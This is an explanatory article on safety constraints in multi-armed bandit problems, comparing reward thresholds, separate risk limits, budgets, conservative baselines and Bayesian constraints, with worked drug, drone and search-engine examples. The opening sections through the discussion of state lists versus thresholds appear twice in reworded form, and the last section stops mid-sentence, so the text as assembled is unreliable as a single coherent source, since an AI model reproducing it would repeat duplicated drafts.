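# Safety constraints in bandit problems: thresholds on what an arm yields, and how they differ from unsafe states

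## The bandit problem, the safety threshold and the unsafe state

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options, called arms, and sees how much the chosen arm yields each time. It does not know the yields in advance and can learn about them only by trying the arms. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay out differently.

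In a *safe* bandit problem, some of the arms are dangerous, and the learner has to find out which ones while choosing them rarely or never. Researchers usually count an arm as dangerous when a number it yields, either the reward or a separate measure of risk, falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In Markov decision processes, which are more general because actions also change the learner's situation, researchers often label certain situations unsafe and forbid the agent to enter them. The two approaches differ partly in substance and partly just in notation.

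### How a bandit works

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic model, which has K arms and T rounds. In round t the algorithm picks an arm aₜ and observes a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and each pull is an independent draw from it, so an arm with a mean reward of 0.6 may well yield 0 on a given pull. The algorithm does not observe what the other arms would have yielded. In a drug trial, the arms are treatments, each patient is a round, and the reward measures how well the treatment worked.

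Often the learner also sees some information, called the context, before it chooses an arm. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) uses web search as its example. The user's query is the context, the ranked list of documents that the search engine shows is the arm, and the user's clicks are the reward. A list that suits one query can be useless for another, so there may be no single best arm. The learner therefore looks for a good policy, a rule that assigns arms to contexts.

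An algorithm that always picks arm 1 never finds out whether arm 2 is better. It has to spend some rounds on gathering information (exploration) and others on using what it already has (exploitation). The usual score for how well it manages this is regret, the reward it loses by comparison with always playing the best arm. If m is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a) the mean reward of arm a, then

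R(T) = m·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Suppose the best drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 40%. An algorithm that gives the worse drug to 100 patients out of 1,000 has a regret of 100 × 0.2, or 20 expected cures.

### Why good algorithms try bad arms

To choose well, the algorithm must account for the uncertainty in its averages. After n pulls of an arm, Slivkins puts an interval around its average reward, with a margin of √(2 log T / n) on either side. The top of the interval is the upper confidence bound and the bottom is the lower confidence bound. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², the true means of all the arms lie inside their intervals in every round. Halving the margin takes four times as many pulls. With T = 10,000, it is about 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.21 after 400.

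The algorithm UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest upper bound. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.60 over 400 pulls and arm B 0.40 over 100 pulls. The upper bounds are then about 0.81 for A and 0.83 for B, so UCB1 picks B even though B has the lower average. UCB1 does this by design. As Slivkins explains, an upper bound can be high because the arm yields high rewards or because the algorithm has hardly explored it, and either is a reason to try it. If B really is bad, further pulls narrow its interval and UCB1 mostly stops choosing it.

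It can take many pulls to learn that an arm is bad. For an arm whose mean is 0.2 below the best, Slivkins's analysis only guarantees that UCB1 pulls it no more than about 1,840 times in 10,000 rounds, though the typical number should be much smaller. A better algorithm would not remove the problem. Slivkins shows that telling an arm with mean 1/2 from one with mean (1 + ε)/2 takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls, and that every bandit algorithm has regret of order √(KT) or more on some instance. These lower bounds assume that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. If similar arms have similar rewards, the learner can learn about one arm by pulling another, and much of the work on safe bandits depends on this.

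### Where this is unacceptable

Regret is a total over all rounds, so later gains can make up for the small loss from a bad pull. In a drug trial, however, the people who bear the loss are not the ones who get the gains.

Slivkins gives the design of "ethical" medical trials as the original application of bandits. A conventional randomised trial assigns patients to every treatment with equal probability, so in a trial with K treatments an average of (K − 1)/K of the patients get something other than the best one, as *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out. With four treatments, that is three quarters of the patients. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, one researcher recalls thinking it unethical to keep randomising patients to therapies that were already doing poorly, then learning that trialists did just that and avoided the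 dilemma by blinding themselves to the outcomes. A bandit algorithm that shifts patients towards the better drug improves the average outcome compared with such a trial, but it doesn't protect the individual patient who gets an unfamiliar drug because its upper bound happens to be high.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) is motivated by the treatment of patients with spinal cord injuries. Each arm is a pattern of electrical stimulation, and some patterns could cause severe discomfort or physical harm. GP-UCB, a version of UCB for large sets of arms in which similar arms have similar rewards, does not restrict which arms it samples, and Sui and colleagues found it unsafe both in theory and in their experiments.

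The same problem arises in robotics. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone. Here an arm is one setting of the controller's parameters, and the reward is how well the drone flies with it. Methods that improve the controller in small steps tend to keep it stable, but Bayesian optimisation, which is closely related to bandit algorithms, tends to jump to settings far from the starting one because those are the most informative. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that this often produces unstable controllers and system failures early on. The uncertainty bonus that makes UCB efficient leads the learner to try settings that nobody has checked for safety.

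The harm can also be small in each round but add up over many rounds. Jagerman and colleagues compared a learning search engine with the fixed system it was meant to replace, on a scale where a perfect ranking earns one point per round. On a dataset with few relevant documents and nearly random clicks, one ordinary online learner was about 138,000 points behind the fixed system after ten million rounds. On two other datasets with equally noisy clicks, the same learner finished far ahead. Unrestricted exploration therefore does not always hurt, but the operator finds out only afterwards whether it did.

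### Adding states

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a set of states to the bandit problem. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), so its choice affects both its immediate reward and the state it faces next. The agent looks for a policy, here a rule that maps states to actions, with the highest expected total reward.

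A bandit is a Markov decision process (MDP) with one state. *A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes it as an MDP whose actions cannot change the environment, as does *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026). In the usual contextual bandit, the context varies from round to round, much as a state does, but actions do not affect it. For example, the treatment given to one patient does not change the next patient's symptoms.

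A bandit learner has the same arms available in every round, however bad its last choice was, whereas in an MDP an action that is harmless in itself can take the agent to a state from which every route ends badly. Sui and colleagues rely on this difference, and say that because decisions in their setting cause no state transitions, they get simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than work on safe exploration in MDPs. In the drone example, a crash would break the assumption of no state transitions, because the next trial would not begin from where the last one did. The bandit model remains a fair description as long as every trial is safe, so here the safety constraint also helps to keep the model accurate.

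### A list of states or a threshold on arms

The most direct way to tell an agent about danger is to give it a list. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a definition by Hans and colleagues in which humans label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a formulation in which the set of unsafe states is simply part of the problem statement, and the constraint limits how often the agent may expect to be in it. (Other MDP work requires instead that the agent can always get back to where it came from.)

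Sui and colleagues don't give their learner such a list. They fix a reward threshold h and require that f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t, where f(x) is the mean reward of arm x. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) notes that safety in bandits can mean that an arm's expected cost is below a threshold with high probability, while safety in control usually concerns which region of the state space the system reaches.

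But a threshold implies a list too. The arms that break the rule form the set

{x : f(x) < h}

and this is an unsafe set in just the sense in which a list of forbidden states is one. Take four doses of a drug with mean rewards of 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20, and let h be 0.5. The unsafe set consists of the last two doses. Anyone who knew f could write that down before the trial began, delete the two doses, and run UCB1 on the rest, and there would be no safety problem left to study.

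The learner does not know f, so it does not know the safe set. Sui and colleagues say so explicitly, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say the same of the drone's safe controller settings. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) describes the safe set in this kind of work as fixed but initially unknown. For a single-state problem, I think the real difference between the two cases is whether the learner has been told what is unsafe, since the danger is equally definite in both.

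## The bandit problem, the safety threshold and the unsafe state

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options, or arms, in every round and sees how much that arm pays. It does not know the payoffs beforehand and can learn them only by trying the arms. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay differently.

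In a *safe* bandit problem, some of the arms are dangerous, and the learner has to find out which ones while choosing them rarely or never. Researchers usually count an arm as dangerous when a number it yields, either the reward or a separate measure of risk, falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In Markov decision processes, a more general class of problems in which actions also change the learner's situation, researchers often label certain situations unsafe and forbid the learner to enter them. The two approaches differ partly in substance and partly in notation.

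### How a bandit works

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic model. In each round t of T, the algorithm picks an arm aₜ from K arms and observes a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each pull draws independently from it, so an arm with a mean of 0.6 may well yield 0 on a given pull. The algorithm does not observe the rewards the other arms would have yielded. In a drug trial, the arms are treatments, each patient is a round, and the reward measures how well the treatment worked.

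Often the learner sees some information, called a context, before it chooses an arm. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) uses web search as its example. The user's query is the context, the ranked list of documents shown to the user is the arm, and the user's clicks are the reward. A list that suits one query may be useless for another, so there may be no single best arm. The learner therefore looks for a good policy, which is a rule that assigns an arm to each context.

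An algorithm that always picks arm 1 never finds out whether arm 2 is better. It has to spend some rounds on gathering information (exploration) and others on using what it already has (exploitation). The usual score for how well it manages this is regret, the reward it loses by comparison with always playing the best arm. If m is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a) the mean reward of arm a, then

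R(T) = m·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Suppose the best drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 40%. An algorithm that gives the worse drug to 100 of 1,000 patients has a regret of 100 × 0.2, or 20 expected cures.

### Why good algorithms try bad arms

An arm's average reward so far only estimates its true mean, so Slivkins puts a margin of √(2 log T / n) on either side of the average after n pulls. The top of this interval is the upper confidence bound and the bottom is the lower confidence bound. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true mean lies inside its interval in every round. Halving the margin takes four times as many pulls. With T = 10,000, it is about 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.21 after 400.

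The algorithm UCB1 ("upper confidence bound") tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest upper bound. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.60 over 400 pulls and arm B 0.40 over 100 pulls. Their upper bounds are then about 0.81 and 0.83, so UCB1 picks B, even though the results so far suggest that B is worse. This is deliberate. As Slivkins explains, an upper bound can be high because the arm yields high rewards or because the algorithm has hardly explored it, and either is a reason to try it. If B really is bad, further pulls narrow its interval and UCB1 mostly stops choosing it.

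A learner may need many pulls to find out that an arm is poor. For an arm whose mean is 0.2 below the best, Slivkins's analysis guarantees only that UCB1 will very probably pull it no more than about 1,840 times in 10,000 rounds (the typical number should be much smaller). A better algorithm would not remove the problem. Slivkins shows that telling an arm with mean 1/2 from one with mean (1 + ε)/2 takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls, and that every bandit algorithm has a regret of order √(KT) or more on some instance. These lower bounds are for unrelated arms. If similar arms have similar rewards, the learner can learn about one arm by pulling another, and much of the work on safe bandits depends on this.

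### Where this is unacceptable

Regret is a total over all rounds, so a bad pull is a small loss that later gains can offset. But in a drug trial, different people bear the loss and enjoy the gain.

Slivkins gives the design of "ethical" medical trials as the original application of bandits. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out that a conventional randomised trial assigns patients to each of K treatments with equal probability, so on average (K − 1)/K of them don't get the best one. With four treatments, that is three quarters of the patients. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a researcher who came to bandits around 1971 recalls thinking it unethical to keep randomising patients to therapies that were already doing poorly, then learning that trialists did just that and avoided the dilemma by blinding themselves to the outcomes.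 A bandit algorithm that shifts patients towards the better drug is better for patients on average, but it does not guarantee a safe outcome for a patient who gets an unfamiliar drug because its upper confidence bound is high.

In one application that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) consider in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, the arms are patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and a bad choice could cause severe discomfort or physical harm. They point out that GP-UCB, a version of UCB for large sets of arms in which similar arms have similar rewards, does not restrict which arms it samples. It therefore cannot guarantee safety, and it did not stay safe in their experiments.

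The same problem arises in robotics. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the controller of a small four-rotor drone. Each arm is one setting of the controller's parameters, and the reward is how well the drone flies with it. Methods that improve the controller step by step typically keep it stable. Bayesian optimisation, a close relative of the bandit algorithms, instead tends to jump to settings far from the starting one, because those are the most informative. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that this often produces unstable controllers and system failures early on. The uncertainty bonus that makes UCB efficient also leads it to try settings that nobody has checked for safety.

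The damage can also be small in each round and build up over many rounds. Jagerman and colleagues compared search engines that learn from clicks with a fixed baseline system, on a scale where a perfect ranking earns one point per round. On a dataset with few relevant documents and nearly random clicks, one ordinary online learner was about 138,000 points behind the baseline after ten million rounds. On two other datasets with similarly noisy clicks, it finished far ahead. Unrestricted exploration therefore does not always hurt, but the operator only finds out afterwards whether it did.

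### Adding states

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a set of states to a bandit. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), so its choice affects both its immediate reward and its next state. The agent looks for a policy, here a rule from states to actions, with the highest expected total reward.

A bandit is an MDP with only one state. *A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes it as an MDP whose actions cannot change the environment, and *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) gives much the same description. Actions also leave the environment unchanged in the usual model with contexts, which vary from round to round much as states do but do not depend on earlier actions. For example, the drug given to one patient does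 not affect the next patient's symptoms.

A bandit learner that makes a terrible choice has the same arms available in the next round, so no arm can lead into a trap. In an MDP, an action that is harmless in itself can still take the agent to a state from which every route ends badly. Sui and colleagues get simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than work on safe exploration in MDPs because decisions in their setting cause no state transitions. This assumption needs some care with the drone, since after a crash the next trial does not begin from where the last one did. The bandit model remains a fair description as long as every trial is safe, so here the safety constraint also helps to keep the model true.

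### A list of states or a threshold on arms

The most direct way to tell an agent about danger is to give it a list. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a definition by Hans and colleagues in which humans label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a formulation in which the set of unsafe states is simply part of the problem statement, and the constraint limits how often the agent may expect to be in it. (Other MDP work requires instead that the agent can always get back to where it came from.)

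Sui and colleagues write f(x) for the mean reward of arm x, fix a reward threshold h, and require that f(xₜ) ≥ h for the arm xₜ chosen in every round t. Because the limit is on the mean, noise can still push a single reward from a safe arm below h. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) notes that safety in bandits can mean that an arm's expected cost is below a threshold with high probability, while safety in control usually concerns which region of the state space the system reaches.

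But a threshold implies a list too. The arms that break the rule form the set

{x : f(x) < h}

and this is an unsafe set in just the sense in which a list of forbidden states is one. Take four doses of a drug with mean rewards of 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20, and let h be 0.5. The unsafe set consists of the last two doses. Anyone who knew f could write that down before the trial began, delete the two doses and run UCB1 on the rest, and there would be no safety problem left to study.

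The learner does not know f, so it does not know the safe set. Sui and colleagues say this explicitly, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say the same of the drone's safe controller settings. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) also describes the safe set in this kind of work as fixed but initially unknown.

The learner can certify arms one by one. If an arm's lower confidence bound is at or above h, the arm is safe with high probability and joins the certified safe set. Certifying an arm by direct trial can take many pulls. Suppose the best dose averages 0.70. Its margin has to shrink to 0.2 before the lower bound reaches 0.5, which with T = 10,000 takes about 460 patients, all of whom get a dose not yet known to be safe. Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm avoids this by starting from a seed set of arms known to be safe and assuming that similar arms have similar rewards, so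 that pulls of a safe arm can help certify similar ones. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, allow some unsafe pulls but ensure that the number of such pulls grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Safety problems differ in whether an arm or a state can be unsafe, and separately in whether the learner gets a list of what is unsafe or a threshold. Neither difference fully separates bandits from MDPs. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) sorts earlier work by what can be unsafe, and groups one study of MDPs with the safe bandits because only actions can be unsafe in it. Wachi and colleagues describe MDP problems with a threshold on the cost of each step, and trace the aim of staying safe during learning to Sui and colleagues' bandit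 paper.

### Reward or risk

Sui and colleagues require the reward itself to stay above the threshold. *Safety-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandit* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2017) instead constrains a risk that is separate from the reward. In each round, the environment produces a context and, for every arm, a cost and a risk. The learner, which tries to minimise cost instead of maximising reward, picks an arm and sees only that arm's cost and risk. The risk might be the probability that a robot hits an obstacle, or the severity of side effects in a clinical trial. The paper's algorithm, EXP4.R, is designed to keep the average risk over all rounds at or below a threshold β.

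"Constraints on arm rewards" therefore describes Sui and colleagues literally and Sun and colleagues only loosely. The unsafe set is a looser fit as well. Sun and colleagues do not assume that risks follow a fixed distribution, so the arms above β in one round may be below it in the next, and since the limit is on the average, a single round above β does not break it. (Chen and colleagues also use a separate risk, but they put the threshold on each arm's mean risk and penalise every round that exceeds it, which they consider the right standard for clinical trials.)

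How much reward a learner gives up for safety also depends on which signal is constrained. When the constraint is on the reward itself, the arm with the highest reward is safe as long as any arm is, so the constraint only restricts how the learner searches for it. When the constraint is on a separate risk signal, the arm with the highest reward can be the most dangerous one, and then even a learner that knew every arm's reward and risk would have to accept a lower reward to stay safe.

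## What is constrained: the reward, a separate risk, a baseline or a budget

The best choice of arm can depend on the exact form of the constraint. Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.9 and a mean risk of 0.6, arm B has 0.6 and 0.2, and arm C has 0.3 and 0. If these were drugs, A would be very effective with bad side effects, and C would be little better than a placebo. Assume for now that the learner knows all six numbers, so that any reward it gives up is due to the constraint and not to learning.

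The table shows the best the learner can do under each of six constraints from the literature. In the formulas, μ(a) is the mean reward of arm a, ν(a) is its mean risk, aₜ is the arm chosen in round t, and πₜ(a) is the probability that the learner picks arm a in that round. The risk threshold β is 0.3.

| What the limit applies to | Formula | Best play in the example | Reward per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
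| Mean reward of every arm played | μ(aₜ) ≥ h for every t | A always (h = 0.5) | 0.9 |
| Mean risk of every arm played | ν(aₜ) ≤ β for every t | B always | 0.6 |
| Expected risk of each random choice | Σₐ πₜ(a)·ν(a) ≤ β for every t | A with probability 1/4, otherwise B | 0.675 |
| Average risk over all rounds | (1/T)·Σₜ ν(aₜ) ≤ β | A in a quarter of the rounds, otherwise B | 0.675 |
| Total consumption | Σₜ (consumption in round t) ≤ budget | the same, if the budget is 300 units of risk for 1,000 rounds | 0.675 |
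| Cumulative reward, compared with a baseline arm b | Σₛ≤ₜ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ(b)·t for every t | A always (baseline C, α = 0.1) | 0.9 |

Arm A has twice the permitted risk, so the limit on each arm's risk rules it out. The limits on a random choice, an average or a total only restrict how often the learner can play it, and the two limits on reward let the learner play it in every round. Calling an algorithm safe therefore means little without stating which of these limits it keeps.

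### A limit on every arm

With h = 0.5, the reward threshold of Sui and colleagues rules out only C, the one arm that carries no risk. A reward threshold protects people only where a low reward is itself the harm. This is roughly true of the drone, but not of a drug if the reward is the cure rate and leaves out side effects.

A limit on each arm's mean risk suits the drug better. Chen and colleagues apply it by charging the learner, for each round, the larger of two amounts:

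max(μ* − μ(aₜ), ν(aₜ) − β)

where μ* is the mean reward of the best safe arm, here B's 0.6. Playing C costs 0.3, because C earns 0.3 less than B. Playing A also costs 0.3, because its risk is 0.3 above the limit, and A's higher reward does nothing to reduce the charge. An arm with a reward of 0.9 and a risk of 0.31 would cost only 0.01 per play. Chen and colleagues intend this: in a drug trial, they regard slightly more nausea in a few patients as an acceptable price for finding a dose that works. So a learner that does not yet know the risks will play A sometimes, but it cannot make up for doing so with the extra cures.

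### A limit on a random choice, or on the average

In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses a probability for each arm and then draws one arm at random. The limit applies to the expected risk of the draw, so the arm drawn may itself exceed the limit. If the learner plays A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected risk is 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches the limit of 0.3 at p = 1/4. The expected reward is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675. Mixing A with C instead would allow A half the time but earn only 0.6, the same as B alone. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the learner never needs to mix more than two arms with one limit, or more than m + 1 arms with m limits.

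In 2011, Avner and Mannor, in *Stochastic Bandits with Pathwise Constraints*, had found the same pattern for a limit on the average over all rounds. Unless a single arm is best on both counts, the best policy combines an arm above the limit with one at or below it. If their mean risks are ν₁ and ν₂, the riskier arm's share of the rounds is

(β − ν₂) / (ν₁ − ν₂)

which for A and B is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. Their application is cognitive radio, in which a device looks for spare capacity on a network where other users have priority. The arms are ways of transmitting, and the device has to keep its average power below a limit. Each choice lasts only a moment, so a brief burst of high power matters little if quieter periods follow.

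Both limits allow a reward of 0.675, but they spread the risk differently. Under the limit on each draw, each of 1,000 patients has the same one-in-four chance of getting A. Under the limit on the average, the kind Sun and colleagues also use, the doctor could give A to the first 250 patients and B to the rest. In both cases, about 250 people get a drug with twice the permitted risk.

Chen and colleagues object to both for this reason. They consider one arm with reward 1/2 and no risk, and another with reward 1 and risk 1. With β = 0.3, the best policy under either limit plays the second arm in 30% of the rounds, and any algorithm with low regret has to do nearly the same. They argue that it does no good in a clinical trial to alternate between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses. The objection is convincing where each round affects a different person. It is much less convincing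 for the radio, because the same device uses the power in every round and can make up for high use in one round with low use in another.

Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint is looser than a limit on the arm played, and count the larger reward it allows as an advantage. They also require an arm that the learner knows from the start to be safe. If its risk is c₀, their bound on regret for K arms is of order √(KT)/(β − c₀), up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows as c₀ approaches the limit β, because a safe arm close to the limit leaves the learner little room to mix in unfamiliar arms. It is three times as large if the known arm is B (β − c₀ = 0.1) as it is with C (β − c₀ = 0.3).

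### A budget for the whole run

An average risk of 0.3 over 1,000 rounds is a total risk of 300. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies limits on totals in general. Each pull yields a reward and uses some amount of one or more resources, and the process ends as soon as total use of any resource exceeds its budget. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible before then.

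Suppose the budget is 300 units of risk. A learner that always plays A uses it up in about 500 rounds and stops with a reward of 450. One that always plays B uses 200 units over all 1,000 rounds and earns 600. The mixture of A and B uses the whole budget over all 1,000 rounds and earns 675. The gain from mixing can be much larger with several resources. If each of d arms uses up a different resource and all have the same reward, rotating through them earns d times as much as playing any one alone. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best policy that could adapt to the remaining budgets, instead of the best single arm.

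One of their algorithms sets a price on each resource, including time, and adjusts the prices as it runs. In each round, it plays the arm with the highest estimated reward relative to its cost. In the example, at prices of 0.75 per unit of risk and 0.45 per round, A costs 0.9 and B costs 0.6, equal to their rewards. C costs 0.45 but earns only 0.3. A and B therefore give the same reward per unit of cost and C gives less, so the learner mixes A and B.

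Badanidiyuru and colleagues consider a shop that experiments with prices while its stock lasts, a website that shows advertisements until the advertisers' money runs out, and a medical trial with a limited supply of materials. In each case, only the amount left matters, not the round in which the learner used the rest. A budget for side effects would be different, because the harm would fall on individual patients.

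### A baseline to stay close to

A company with a working system may care less about a fixed threshold than about not doing much worse than it does now. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a firm that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The current version is the default arm. After every round t, the total reward so far must be at least (1 − α) times what the default arm would have earned by then, where α is 0.1 for this firm. A single round may go badly as long as earlier rounds have earned enough above this minimum.

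If the baseline is C, the learner has to earn an average of 0.27 per round. Every arm in the example does that, so a learner that knows the rewards can play A from the start. If the baseline is B, the requirement is 0.54. Each play of B then adds 0.06 to the slack, each play of A adds 0.36, and each play of C subtracts 0.24, so the learner can play C once for every four plays of B. The constraint now limits how often the learner can play C, the harmless arm, while playing A, the dangerous arm, helps the learner meet it.

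A learner that does not know the rewards has to allow for an untried arm yielding nothing. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm that ordinary UCB would play. It then calculates the slack that would remain after playing that arm, using the arms' lower confidence bounds and the default arm's mean, which is assumed to be known. If the slack is zero or more, it plays the arm. Otherwise, it plays the default. With C as the default and α = 0.1, it begins with nine rounds of C. These yield 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, which is exactly what the constraint requires after ten rounds, so it can try another arm in the tenth.

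The simplest alternative is to play the default arm until there is enough slack to cover anything UCB might later lose. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the usual regret bound by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the default arm's mean reward. With B as the default arm and α = 0.1, that factor is about 17. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors. The rest of its bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but this term does not. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid added regret of about this size, even if the constraint applies only to the final total.

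The early rounds still matter in practice. In simulations, the default arm had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative was better at 0.6, and three were worse at 0.4. An algorithm that had to meet the constraint only at the end achieved low regret by exploring early, but broke the constraint while doing so. Conservative UCB met the constraint throughout, and its regret came close to that of ordinary UCB in the long run.

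Later work extends the idea to baselines that choose different arms in different contexts. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) assumes that an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that the learner must estimate. Its algorithm's regret is at most that of ordinary linear UCB over the exploration rounds, plus the number of baseline rounds times the largest possible regret in a baseline round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also uses baseline rounds to build up a budget for exploring.

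These guarantees concern mean rewards, so bad luck can still push a firm's actual takings below the required level. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the limit to the rewards that the learner has actually received. Their example is a start-up that has debts to pay and cannot accept any chance of falling short. Before it tries an arm, their algorithm checks that the total would still be high enough if the arm yielded zero, the worst possible reward. The constraint therefore holds with certainty, and the added regret stays below a constant however long the run lasts. The price is a stronger assumption about the default arm, which has to pay a known, constant amount, as a bank deposit does. (Limits on single bad outcomes need other methods again.)

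Jagerman and colleagues allow no loss compared with the search engine already in use, which amounts to setting α to zero. Playing the baseline then builds up no slack, so Conservative UCB would never try an unfamiliar arm. Their algorithm instead learns from the existing system's logs. That system chooses among rankings with known probabilities, so the algorithm can reweight the recorded clicks to estimate how well a new policy would have done. It switches only when the lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance is at least as high as the upper bound for the current one. With their settings, the chance that it deploys a worse policy at any given time is at most 10%. This suits a company with heavy traffic and an existing system that varies what it shows. If the system never shows a certain kind of ranking, the algorithm can't estimate from the logs how users would react to it.

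A stricter version of the baseline constraint applies to each round separately, so good rounds cannot make up for bad ones. The baseline then sets a reward threshold that may change from round to round. With B as the baseline and α = 0.1, this constraint forbids C in every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies this version to many related problems at once, such as recommending films to many users. Each problem has its own unknown weights on d features, but all the weight vectors lie in a common space of much smaller dimension r. With M problems and N rounds, the paper's regret bound is of order √(rNM), ignoring logarithms and a constant, compared with dM√N for solving each problem separately.

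Lin and Moothedath's learner explores safely by taking the baseline action and shifting its features slightly in a random direction. This requires actions that can vary continuously, so it can't be done with three separate drugs. The analysis also assumes that the actions' features are normally distributed, which they admit is restrictive once the learner stops exploring at random and starts choosing actions for their expected reward.

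All the baseline constraints protect whoever depends on the reward, such as a firm that needs revenue, but they do not protect anyone from a risk that the reward leaves out. Chen and colleagues point out that constraining a running total of risk in the same way would not help patients much either, since a series of safe rounds would allow dangerous ones later.

### A limit on what the learner expects

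The constraints so far refer to what the arms really yield, which the learner knows only approximately. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* refers instead to what the learner has reason to expect. The learner starts with a probability distribution for each arm's reward and has one arm whose reward it knows. In every round it chooses probabilities for the arms, and the expected reward of this mixture, given everything it has observed so far, must be at least that of the known arm:

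Σₐ πₜ(a)·E[X(a) | Iₜ] ≥ x₀

where X(a) is the reward of arm a, Iₜ is the information available in round t, and x₀ is the reward of the known arm. The constraint can hold with certainty because the learner always knows its own expectations.

Suppose the known arm C yields 0.3, and the learner has found that B yields 0.6 but expects only 0.1 from A. It may then play A with probability up to 0.6 and B otherwise, since 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3. Each arm's reward is fixed in this model, so a single trial shows that A yields 0.9, and the learner may then always play it. A first trial of an arm that is in fact terrible is just as acceptable if the learner had reason to expect a good reward from it.

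The order in which the learner tries the arms can determine which ones it ever gets to try. In the paper's example, four unknown arms have expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the known arm yields 0. If the learner starts with only the first two arms, which look promising, it may find that both are negative. It then has no arm with a positive expected reward to offset the other two, and must play the known arm forever, even if one of the untried arms is excellent. It does better to start by playing the first arm with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of zero. Promising arms are most useful before they are tried, because the learner can then pair them with unpromising ones.

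The paper is motivated by recommendation systems, where each round serves a different person. Each person gets a mixture of arms that is, as far as the system can tell, at least as good as the known option. This is a reasonable standard for an adviser who has to justify each recommendation on the evidence available at the time. But the constraint applies to the expected value of the whole mixture, so, as with Pacchiano and colleagues' constraint, a person can still draw an arm that nobody would have recommended on its own.

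### A minimum for every arm

Some constraints that look like a reward threshold have the opposite effect. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, require every arm k to bring in at least a set amount λₖ per round on average over the whole run:

E[Σₜ rₜ·1(aₜ = k)] ≥ λₖ·T

where rₜ is the reward in round t and 1(aₜ = k) is 1 if the learner played arm k in that round and 0 otherwise. Sui and colleagues' threshold forbids arms that yield too little, whereas this one obliges the learner to play them more often. If each of the three arms has to bring in 0.03 per round, the learner must play C in at least 10% of the rounds, B in 5% and A in about 3%. It would do best to play A in the remaining rounds too, for a reward of 0.825 per round. Here the constraint does more than permit the dangerous arm, since no policy can satisfy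 it without playing A.

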